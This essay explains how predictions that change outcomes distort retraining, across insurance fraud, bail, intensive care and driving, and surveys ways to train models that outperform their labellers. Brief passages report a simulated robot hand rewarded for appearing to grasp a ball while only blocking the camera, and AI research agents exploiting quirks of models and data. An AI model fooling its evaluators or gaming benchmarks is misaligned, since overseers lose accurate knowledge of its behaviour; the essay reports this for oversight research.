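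Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied the problem for insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. In the paper's simulation, each claim had two features with values between 0 and 1. Both features had a true weight of 1, so they were equally good signs of fraud, but the model's initial estimates of the weights were 2 and 1. Over 1,000 investigations, the usual strategy always chose a claim with the highest value of both features.

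Such claims determine only the sum of the two weights. A model with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fits them as well as the true model, but it gives a claim with only the first feature an 82 percent chance of fraud and a claim with only the second a 62 percent chance, when both should be 73 percent. Over 50 repetitions, the weights learned with the usual strategy converged to the wrong values on average, however many claims were investigated.

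Revelas and colleagues instead select claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. A claim with a probability of 30 percent is then ten times as likely to be investigated as one with 3 percent, but neither is certain to be chosen or left out. With this strategy the weights settled around their true values, though the researchers have not proved that it always works. They also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing learning against immediate gain, on 50 separate groups of claims. It soon identified the groups with a lot of fraud but had trouble with those that had little, because it seldom selected claims from them.

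### What a small rate of random investigation buys

The insurer can also keep investigating the claims its model marks and add a small random sample of the others. Suppose the model marks 2,000 of the month's 10,000 claims, and investigators prove fraud in 600 of those it marks. The insurer draws 2 percent of the remaining 8,000 at random and investigates those 160 just as thoroughly. If 8 of the 160 are fraudulent, the insurer can estimate that about 5 percent of the unmarked claims are fraudulent, or about 400 a month.

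From the sample, the insurer estimates that the model catches about 600 of 1,000 frauds, even though it would seem to catch every known fraud without the sample. With one month of data, the true number of missed frauds could be anywhere from about 130 to 670, and six months at the same rate narrows that range to between 290 and 510.

The sample adds 8 percent to the investigators' work. If they have no spare time, they can investigate it in place of the 160 marked claims with the lowest scores. If 12 percent of those claims are fraudulent, the insurer misses 19 frauds it would have found and finds 8 others, so it finds 11 fewer a month.

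To estimate the overall fraud rate, the insurer has to count each randomly chosen claim 50 times, as it would with a 2 percent unassisted sample. Pooling the labels without these weights gives 608 frauds in 2,160 claims, or 28 percent, when the true rate is about 10 percent. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if a score decides which cases people check, a simple estimate can stay wrong no matter how many cases they check, and it corrects the estimate by reweighting.

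Random investigation is more disruptive than collecting the unassisted sample that a copying model needs. An adjuster can decide a copy of a claim without the customer noticing, but to establish whether a claim was fraudulent, someone has to question the customer and delay the payment. In other fields, random testing may be unacceptable, as no court would release randomly chosen defendants to see which of them commit crimes.

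### Doing without random selection

Statistical corrections are one substitute for random auditing. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, note that insurers fit fraud models to audited claims, which are a highly selected sample chosen by adjusters, and then apply the models to all incoming claims. Models fitted this way overestimate the risk of fraud. To correct for this, Pinquet and colleagues fitted two linked equations, one for whether an adjuster orders an audit and one for whether the claim is fraudulent. Their results were close to those from random auditing but depended somewhat on which claim features they included.

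Human decisions can also fill some of the gaps in measured outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding labels for cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. For example, if every adjuster would pay a certain kind of claim immediately, the insurer labels those claims as honest. This makes sense only if the adjusters agree because they know something about the claims, not because they all follow the same advice panel.

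A third method uses the fact that some people are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call it *contraction*. For bail decisions, it works like this:

1. Find a court where chance decides which judge gets which defendant, so that all judges have similar caseloads.
2. Take the most lenient judge. Suppose she released 900 of 1,000 defendants, so the outcomes of those 900 are known.
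3. Have the model rank the 900 by risk, and remove the riskiest 200 on paper, as if the court had jailed them.
4. Count how many of the remaining 700 failed to appear in court. Suppose it was 84.
5. Compare this with a stricter judge who released 700 of 1,000. If 112 of those failed to appear, the model chose better.

The comparison doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, because the model only selects people to jail from those the lenient judge released. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if the court released any of the 100 people she jailed. It also makes the model look slightly better than it is, since those 100 decisions may have drawn on things only she could see.

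Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law requires judges to consider. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent. Stricter judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but they did not choose the riskiest. If the court had used the model to choose the additional people to jail, it could have prevented about three quarters more failures to appear than the stricter judges did, or matched their results with about half as many additional detentions.

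A broader simulation suggested that replacing the judges' ranking with the model's could reduce failures by up to 24.7 percent without increasing jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures. These larger figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, an assumption that contraction avoids.

Judges may also have had aims that the outcome leaves out, such as preventing violence. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted-payoff bias*. They checked several other kinds of crime, including violent crime, and found that the model could reduce those too. But they could not check for aims that nobody measures, such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job.

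At the insurer, the adjuster who investigates the most claims corresponds to the lenient judge, because her files contain the most outcomes. If she investigated 400 of 1,000 claims, the insurer can have the model select 200 of those 400 and compare the number of frauds among them with the number found by a colleague who investigated 200. This works only if the two adjusters receive similar claims, which they don't if managers send all the suspicious ones to the same person.

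### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Training on outcomes also creates a feedback loop, even when every case has a label. As with the blood-pressure warnings, successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm, and the next model learns to classify patients in danger as safe.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain this in causal terms. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient at the start, Y the harm it wants to prevent, and ρ₀ the first risk score. The first model estimates

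E[Y | X]

which is the risk for a patient with those characteristics when no score exists. The second model, fitted after the first has gone into use, estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

The added term means that the hospital has calculated the first score and given it to doctors, who may have acted on it. The second model's predictions are correct for a hospital that uses the first score, but the hospital removes that condition when it replaces the first score with the second model.

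Suppose the first score shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. Doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. The training data for the new score list the drug among the patients' medicines at the start of the year and show few admissions by the end, so the new score assigns the drug little risk. Doctors who rely on the new score will stop taking patients off the drug. Liley and colleagues compare this to a health service that vaccinates everyone against influenza, sees few cases, and concludes that nobody needs the vaccine.

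With repeated retraining, the scores can then settle at a stable point or keep alternating. Take a kind of patient with a 50 percent risk if nobody treats them. In a hospital where doctors respond gradually, each retraining might give

next score = 50% × (1 − 0.8 × current score)

The successive scores are 50, 30, 38 and 34.8 percent, and they settle at about 35.7 percent. This final score correctly predicts what happens when doctors act on it, but it no longer predicts what would happen without treatment.

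In a second hospital, doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30 percent, and treatment cuts the risk of harm from 50 to 10 percent. The first model predicts 50 percent, so doctors treat everyone and 10 percent come to harm. The second model predicts 10 percent, so doctors treat nobody and 50 percent come to harm. The third model predicts 50 percent again. Each model matches the previous year's harm rate exactly but is wrong for the year in which doctors use it.

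Liley and colleagues proved that the scores end up alternating like this if, near the point of balance, each extra point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by a point or more. If the effect is smaller, the scores can settle, but the result generally isn't the best use of the hospital's limited capacity to treat people. Measured performance may also fall as the developers' methods improve, which could lead a hospital to reject a better model.

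Deterrence can cause the same problem for the insurer's fraud model. In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, which is calibrated with data from a large European insurer, investigating claims with certain warning signs discourages people from making false claims. If this works, those warning signs become rare among proven frauds. A retrained model may then stop selecting claims that have them, and the fraud can return.

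### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

A warning that prevents the harm it predicts is *self-defeating*. A prediction can also be *self-fulfilling*, if people's response to it brings about the predicted result. The intensive-care review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The treatment is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival.

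A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient who has severe lung failure and has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses the machine to such patients from 2020, and they die. After retraining, the model estimates their chance of survival at zero. The machine may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital has no recent records of such patients being treated with it.

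| | Self-defeating prediction | Self-fulfilling prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Blood pressure will soon fall dangerously | The patient will die even with the machine |
| What doctors do | Treat the patient early | Withhold the machine |
| What the record shows | Blood pressure stayed up | The patient died |
| What the next model learns | Such patients are safer than they are | Such patients are beyond help |
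| Measured accuracy | Falls, although the model did good | Stays high, although the model did harm |

According to the review, the models that lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy. A hospital that judges models only by accuracy could therefore keep a harmful one and drop a useful one.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated how much successful treatment degrades predictive models. They simulated the use of models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They held *sensitivity*, the share of deaths the model predicts, at 90 percent and measured *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm.

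| What the hospital did | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrained a model that predicts death, once, after using it | Lost 9 to 39 percent specificity |
| Built a model that predicts death after using one that predicts kidney injury | Lost 8 to 15 percent specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent |

If 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a fall in specificity from 80 to 60 percent raises the number of false alarms from 180 to 360.

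The second result means that using one model can harm another that the hospital hasn't built yet. Preventing a kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records no longer show how often such patients die without a warning. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the hospital group's account of the study, concludes that data from any patient whose care a model influenced may be unsuitable for training others. The losses were measured with simulated doctors, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals seldom know in advance how closely staff will follow a model or how well treatment will work. They found no updating method that worked in every case.

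### Including the treatment in the model

The most direct correction is to predict the outcome separately for each action the doctor might take. The intensive-care review calls this *prediction under intervention*. Suppose 1,000 patients have similar measurements. Doctors treat 800 of them, and 80 of those come to harm. Of the 200 left untreated, 100 come to harm.

| Model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
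| Ignores treatment | 18% |
| Includes treatment, if the patient is treated | 10% |
| Includes treatment, if the patient is not treated | 50% |

The 18 percent figure depends on how many patients the doctors treated. It will fall to 12 percent if doctors start treating 95 percent of such patients, while the other two figures will stay the same. The next doctor can use those two to see what treatment achieves.

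Comparing the 800 treated patients with the 200 untreated ones works only if the two groups are similar. If doctors treated those who looked sickest, and the database doesn't record how patients looked, the comparison makes treatment seem less useful than it is. Data from randomised trials avoid this problem. The model also needs some untreated patients in every risk group, and the more doctors trust a good model, the fewer high-risk patients they leave untreated.

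Liley and colleagues discuss two options besides a holdout set. A hospital can fix the treatment that each score triggers, so that the score's developers know exactly what happened after each prediction and can allow for it. In Europe, this may bring the whole procedure under medical device rules. The hospital can instead keep using the old score and add the new one on top, so that each score is still used in the situation it was fitted to. But repeating this tends to bring all patients towards the same level of risk regardless of cost, and for some kinds of treatment the scores change chaotically.

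### Recording who was treated after a prediction

All of these corrections except the holdout set require a record of what people did after seeing the score. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record model use to keep predictive models viable, and Mount Sinai wants health systems to start tracking affected patients promptly. A hospital should log each score, whether anyone saw it, what treatment followed and when. The insurer should log whether anyone investigated and why, and whether the customer withdrew the claim before the investigation finished. A withdrawal doesn't show whether the claim was fraudulent.

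The log shows how often treatment follows a warning, but not whether a particular doctor would have given the same treatment without the score. Similarly, the insurer can't tell which approvals came from its advice panel. The review suggests using the rate of treatment after warnings to interpret a fall in accuracy. If doctors nearly always act on the warnings and the predicted harm has become rare, the model may be succeeding. If they mostly ignore the warnings and the harm still doesn't occur, the model is probably wrong.

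### Monitoring that allows for treatment

Checking the model only on untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but the rate of harm in that group depends on whom doctors choose to treat. Suppose 500 patients have a 10 percent risk and 500 have a 40 percent risk, and the model predicts both correctly. In the first year, doctors treat half of the high-risk group, and 150 of the 750 untreated patients come to harm, or 20 percent. In the second year, doctors trust the model more and treat 90 percent of the high-risk group, so 70 of the 550 untreated patients come to harm, or 13 percent. The rate has fallen by more than a third, although neither the patients nor the model has changed.

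*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shortcut can still work if the hospital compares patients with the same score. In the example, the rates are 10 and 40 percent in both years. The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same score, treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. It is also valid if doctors use other information but the resulting bias stays constant, because a constant bias cancels out when the hospital looks for change.

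One monitoring procedure was tested on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. It raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model stayed fixed. A continually retrained version of the model adapted and remained calibrated.

A later study by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several ways of monitoring a simulated model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a prediction by arranging an early follow-up appointment. To allow for this, some of the monitoring methods give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for similar patients.

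Monitoring that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but it could be among the slowest when the change affected only one group. Of the procedures that accounted for treatment, the most sensitive checked whether the predictions had become too extreme for any group. It needs no reweighting, but its result is harder to explain to hospital managers than an ordinary accuracy figure.

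Assigning treatments at random sped up detection of a change only when it involved the treatment doctors rarely gave. For the more common treatment, detection was faster with ordinary records because they contained more examples. A hospital may therefore be able to monitor a model without a trial if its records include the reasons doctors chose each treatment.

### From copying drivers to rewarding good driving

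Developers of self-driving cars have also been shifting from copied decisions to measured outcomes. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* for the results, and adjusts itself to increase the reward. The reward is an outcome label for the system's own actions. Waymo's *Imitation is not enough* combined copying with simple rewards for safe driving, which reduced failures in the hardest test situations by more than 38 percent compared with copying alone.

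Crashes on real roads would be a poor source of rewards because they are rare. Waymo's cars have one serious enough for a police report only about every 780,000 miles. Road data also contain the feedback loop. A car that brakes for a child running into the street records no collision, and a model that ignored the braking could learn that such children are in no danger. Selective labels are also a problem, because a recording shows only the result of the action the driver took.

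A simulator helps with all three problems because it can run the same scene again without the braking. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built realistic three-dimensional copies of recorded streets and trained a driving model in them by trial and error. The model lost reward for hitting moving or fixed objects and for straying from an expert driver's path or direction. They also kept some copying in the training to make the car drive more like a person. The resulting model collided about a third as often as models trained only by copying.

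*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) moved further from copying by training a model with a reward based mainly on the share of a route that the car completes. Serious violations end the drive, and lesser ones reduce the reward. After training for 500 million simulated steps, the model was the best learned planner on nuPlan, a test based on recorded traffic. It received the exact positions of other road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

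Both approaches need human judgement. In *RAD*, the expert's path provides information that a collision count leaves out, such as how passengers and other drivers expect a car to drive. In *CaRL*, the developers had to decide which violations should end a drive and how heavily to penalise the others. Waymo's AI critic also has to detect bad driving that caused no crash.

When outcomes are measured in a simulator, the labels also depend on how the simulator behaves. In *RAD*'s simulated streets, the other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. A model can therefore learn to push into a gap that a real driver would have closed, or to wait when a real driver would have let it in.

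## Training a system that is better than the people who labelled its data

An insurer with no reliable outcome data and no simulator can still train a model on its adjusters' decisions. The model can make better decisions than the adjusters because their individual mistakes partly cancel out, but retraining it on their newest decisions can make it worse.

### How a copy can beat its source

Suppose three adjusters each decide 85 percent of claims correctly, and their errors are independent, so that one adjuster's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are right, which happens with a probability of

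0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

With five adjusters, the majority is right on 97 percent of claims.

Most training files contain only one decision per claim, but they include decisions by different adjusters on many similar claims. A model that picks the more common answer among similar claims is in effect taking a majority vote of the adjusters. If 85 of 100 similar claims have the right label, the model gets all 100 right.

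A majority vote doesn't correct errors that all the labellers share. Suppose that 10 percent of claims contain an inflated repair bill that every adjuster misses, and that each adjuster also makes independent mistakes on the other claims, so that each is right on 85 percent of claims overall. A majority vote of three adjusters is then right on 89 percent of claims, and a panel of any size can't exceed 90 percent.

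Psychologists noticed the effect of cancelling errors long before modern machine learning. According to *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021), Goldberg showed in 1970 that a model trained to mimic experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts on new cases.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained language models on games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to continue the text of a game and never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against a standard chess program. Models trained on games between players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at a rating of about 1,500.

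The model outperformed its teachers only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives a move a 30 percent probability plays it 30 percent of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model which reproduces its teachers' mixture of moves exactly can't do better than the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. A model that chooses the most probable move instead plays the one with the most support among its teachers, as in a vote.

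Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were also less varied. Three models are too few to establish the explanation, but it fits the fact that averaging people's decisions does not remove the errors they share. Zhang and colleagues also stress that they found a way to remove mistakes, not evidence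 that a model can invent solutions no expert would think of.

A copy can also combine the strengths of specialists. Suppose one adjuster is always right about burglaries, a second about leaks and a third about storm damage, but each guesses on the other two kinds of claim. Each adjuster is right on two thirds of claims. Two thirds of the labels for each kind of claim are also right, so a model that can tell the three kinds apart and picks the more common answer is always right. The insurer should be careful with this method after a rule change, because it discards the minority answer even when that answer is correct. This is why the insurer's model kept paying claims for small leaks after the adjusters had started to investigate them.

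A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another, though many developers assume it can't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In the simplest one, two simulated people labelled 1,000 training cases between them, partly at random. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.16 with each other, while the model trained on their labels scored 0.35 with them. A model could still agree with the two people more than they agreed with each other when they had different standards, but not when it lacked too much of the information they used. An insurer's model that has no access to the customer's voice may have this problem.

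### Why agreement becomes a harmful target

Let a be the share of yes-or-no questions that a model answers correctly, and h the share that an adjuster answers correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of cases on which they agree is

a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

For an adjuster who is right 85 percent of the time, this gives the following figures:

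| Who answers | Right answers | Agreement with the adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Another adjuster, equally good | 85% | 74.5% |
| A better model | 95% | 81.5% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 85% |
| A perfect copy of the adjuster, mistakes included | 85% | 100% |

An insurer that chose its model by agreement with the adjuster would replace the 95 percent model with the copy and lose 10 points of accuracy. Agreement is still a useful measure while a model is poor. If the errors stay independent, each extra point of accuracy in this example adds 0.7 points of agreement. But any agreement above 85 percent requires repeating some of the adjuster's mistakes.

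Retraining can teach a model only those mistakes that follow a pattern. The model can learn that adjusters pay inflated repair bills, but it can't predict that an adjuster will misread a date on a particular claim next week. Suppose a perfect model flags the 10 percent of claims with inflated bills, while the adjusters pay them all and make unpredictable mistakes on another 5 percent of claims. The model agrees with the adjusters on 85 percent of claims. After retraining on their decisions, it pays the inflated bills too, so its agreement rises to 95 percent and its accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent.

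The formula is also symmetrical, so we can't tell from the agreement rate between one model and one adjuster which of them is better. When the insurer hid the model's advice, adjusters reached the same answer as the model on 80 percent of claims. If their errors are independent, this could mean that the adjusters are right 85 percent of the time and the model 93 percent, or the reverse.

If several people label the same cases, their agreement with one another gives more information. Xu and colleagues derived two limits from it:

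- The average person's accuracy is at most about the square root of the average agreement between pairs of people.
- The model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the people's majority answer.

Suppose five adjusters agree with one another on 74.5 percent of claims, so their average accuracy is at most about 86 percent. A model that is right 95 percent of the time would agree with their majority on 93 percent of claims. The insurer could conclude that the model is better than the average adjuster without knowing the correct answers. To allow for sampling error, it would need all five to read more than 1,000 claims, which would cost over $50,000 at $10 a reading. Using this method, Xu and colleagues concluded that some language models were already better than people at judging the tone of a text and whether one sentence follows from another.

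The second limit assumes that when the majority is wrong on a yes-or-no question, the model is right at least half the time. Copying models may violate this assumption, because a model that has learned the adjusters' shared mistakes will usually be wrong on the same claims. A perfect copy of the majority would pass the test with an apparent accuracy of 100 percent. The method is therefore safer for a model trained on other data than for one trained on the same adjusters' decisions.

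### Stopping human labels, or improving them

The insurer can stop adding human labels once it has good evidence that the model is more accurate than the people who label the data. This costs nothing and prevents the model from relearning their mistakes. But the model then learns nothing about new rules or new kinds of fraud, and without checkable answers nobody can tell when it has become less accurate than the adjusters again.

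It may be better for people to hand over only some cases to the system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares a language model with people who checked whether statements were factually correct. When the model's confidence was high, it was more accurate than the people, even when they had help from AI, but the people were more accurate when its confidence was low.

Suppose the insurer's model is confident about 80 percent of claims and is right on 97 percent of those, while adjusters are right on 86 percent of them. On the remaining claims, the model is right 70 percent of the time and adjusters 80 percent. Across all claims, the model alone is right 91.6 percent of the time and adjusters alone 84.8 percent. If adjusters decide only the claims on which the model has low confidence, overall accuracy rises to 93.6 percent. Their decisions on those claims are also the ones worth adding to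 the training data. To find the confidence level below which adjusters should decide, the insurer needs some claims at every level of confidence whose correct outcomes are known. Wherever it drops human labels, the model's confident mistakes will remain.

The insurer can also pay for better labels. A *panel* is a group of people who decide the same case separately, and *adjudication* means that someone with more time or experience settles their disagreements. Suppose an ordinary reading costs $10, an hour's investigation costs $60, and the senior investigator is right on 95 percent of disputed claims. If the adjusters are each right 85 percent of the time with independent errors, the options compare as follows:

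| Procedure | Right labels | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One adjuster | 85% | $10 |
| Two adjusters, and a third if they disagree | 94% | $23 |
| Two adjusters, and a senior investigator if they disagree | 96.5% | $35 |
| Five adjusters, majority vote | 97% | $50 |

Calling the third adjuster only when the first two disagree gives the same result as having all three vote, because two matching votes are already a majority. Every procedure that uses more than one adjuster would do worse if the adjusters tended to make the same mistakes. If two adjusters both miss an inflated bill, they don't disagree, so the claim never reaches the investigator unless the insurer also sends some undisputed claims.

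A panel may be worth less for training than these figures indicate, because the model already averages over similar claims. The model may learn as much from $23 spent on two different claims as from $23 spent on one. Panels are more useful for rare claims, because the file contains few similar cases to average.

### Letting people judge with the machine's help

Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. One approach is to have a machine help the supervisor, since checking a specific point is often easier than noticing it. A model might point out possible flaws in an answer, or two models might argue for opposite answers while a person judges the *debate*. At the insurer, a program could flag that an invoice number appears on an older claim, and the adjuster could check the two documents herself.

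*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews research in which machine-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. It also describes a study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

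*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. People who started with a wrong belief corrected it through debate, but weaker AI judges did not. A company that uses a small model as the judge to save money can't assume it will respond to arguments as a person would. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more optimistic about using weak judges' verdicts as training labels. The papers may differ because the first paper's experiments deliberately gave some of the AI judges mistaken beliefs to overcome.

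Any label produced with such help is an assisted decision, so retraining on it can feed the adviser's errors back into the adviser. Good advice doesn't guarantee a good label, since people in the packing experiment often overrode answers that were better than their own. Without checkable answers, the insurer can't tell whether a critique convinced an adjuster because it was right or because it was persuasive.

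People can also give harmful feedback because they are mistaken about what a system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera, and they gave it a good rating. Training on those ratings rewarded the system for putting the hand there.

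Lang and Forré propose estimating what the evaluator believed and crediting the rating to that. In their theory, what happened has certain features, such as "the hand holds the ball", and the person attaches a value to each. The rating is

the sum, over all features, of (how far the person believes the feature is present × its value to the person)

If the system is told that the evaluator believed the ball was in the hand, it can learn that she values grasping rather than hovering. An insurer could similarly ask adjusters to record the facts they relied on. If an adjuster paid a claim because he believed the invoice was genuine, the system can then treat his decision as evidence for paying genuine invoices, even if this one was forged.

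The method can't always recover what people value. If evaluators always believe that two features occur together, you can't tell from their ratings which one they like. Lang and Forré worked out when this ambiguity disappears, but they have not tested the method in practice, where nobody has a complete list of the features evaluators consider or of what they believe.

### Training a strong model on weaker supervision

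A large language model learns a great deal from text before anyone trains it for a particular task. This *pretraining* may already have taught it what an altered invoice looks like. If so, labels from adjusters only have to show it which question to answer, and they can do that even if some of them are wrong.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They used a small model in place of the fallible human supervisor:

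1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its mistakes became part of the labels.
2. They trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained an identical large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (ceiling − small model's accuracy)

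If the small model is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50 percent. A student that only imitated the small model would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on the weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
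| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

The reward for confidence is an extra term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. It did not help in every setting, and an insurer would have reason to be cautious, because it also makes a confidently wrong student more certain of its mistake.

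The experiments show why agreement with the supervisor is a poor target. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training, then fell before it had seen every example once, because it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. In the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor's. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to learn them.

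Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. A future model that predicts people well might imitate human mistakes more readily than their student models imitated a small model's mistakes. The student models had also already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, so they already had the relevant knowledge. Such text may not exist for abilities beyond those people have demonstrated.

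Later theory supports the advice to avoid long training on weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor must itself do well on new cases and have well-calibrated probabilities. Excessive training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested whether people could label only easy cases and leave the model to work out the hard ones, using six sets of questions divided into ten levels of difficulty. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. An insurer should therefore not expect thousands of routine leak claims to teach a model to recognise an elaborate staged accident.

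### Using no human labels at all

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the supervisor's labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds consistent:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, such as eight.
2. Pick another example, or one with a label already, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
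3. Correct any contradictions. Two different answers to the same sum, for instance, can't both be right.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. Sometimes keep one that lowers the score, but less and less often as the search continues.

The score is

α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The rule against contradictions prevents the trivial solution of giving every example the same label.

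Training on the labels from this search gave 90.9 percent accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 percent for training on correct labels. For checking solutions to maths problems, the figures were 77.0 and 78.1 percent. For judging which of two chatbot replies was better, the method reached 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for training on ordinary human labels. The model surpassed people most clearly at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80 percent of the time, while five human annotators were right about 60 percent of the time.

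The researchers also trained a chat assistant without human preference labels, basing it on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, it scored about the same as one trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic model, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the tests with known answers.

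Consistent labels don't guarantee that the model is answering the intended question. Labels that separate long claims from short ones are as consistent as labels that separate fraudulent claims from honest ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests several methods of this general kind on data with a distracting feature like length, and the feature misled all of them. Some methods also did badly when one answer was much more common than the other, as at an insurer, where honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones. Combining several predictors helped with some distracting features but did not solve the problem. Without any correct answers to check against, people may not notice such failures.

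By 2026, AI systems were improving the training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent on a set of chat preferences. The nine agents reached 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 78 percent, estimates how often the weak model errs on different kinds of example. It combines these estimates with the strong model's own predictions to calculate the probability that each label is right, then trains the strong model on those probabilities.

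Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 94 percent in maths and 47 percent in coding. The second-best method reached 75 percent in maths but made coding results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the result improved by only half a point, which could be chance. The original experiments used much smaller models, and the agents had tended to exploit quirks of those models and their data.

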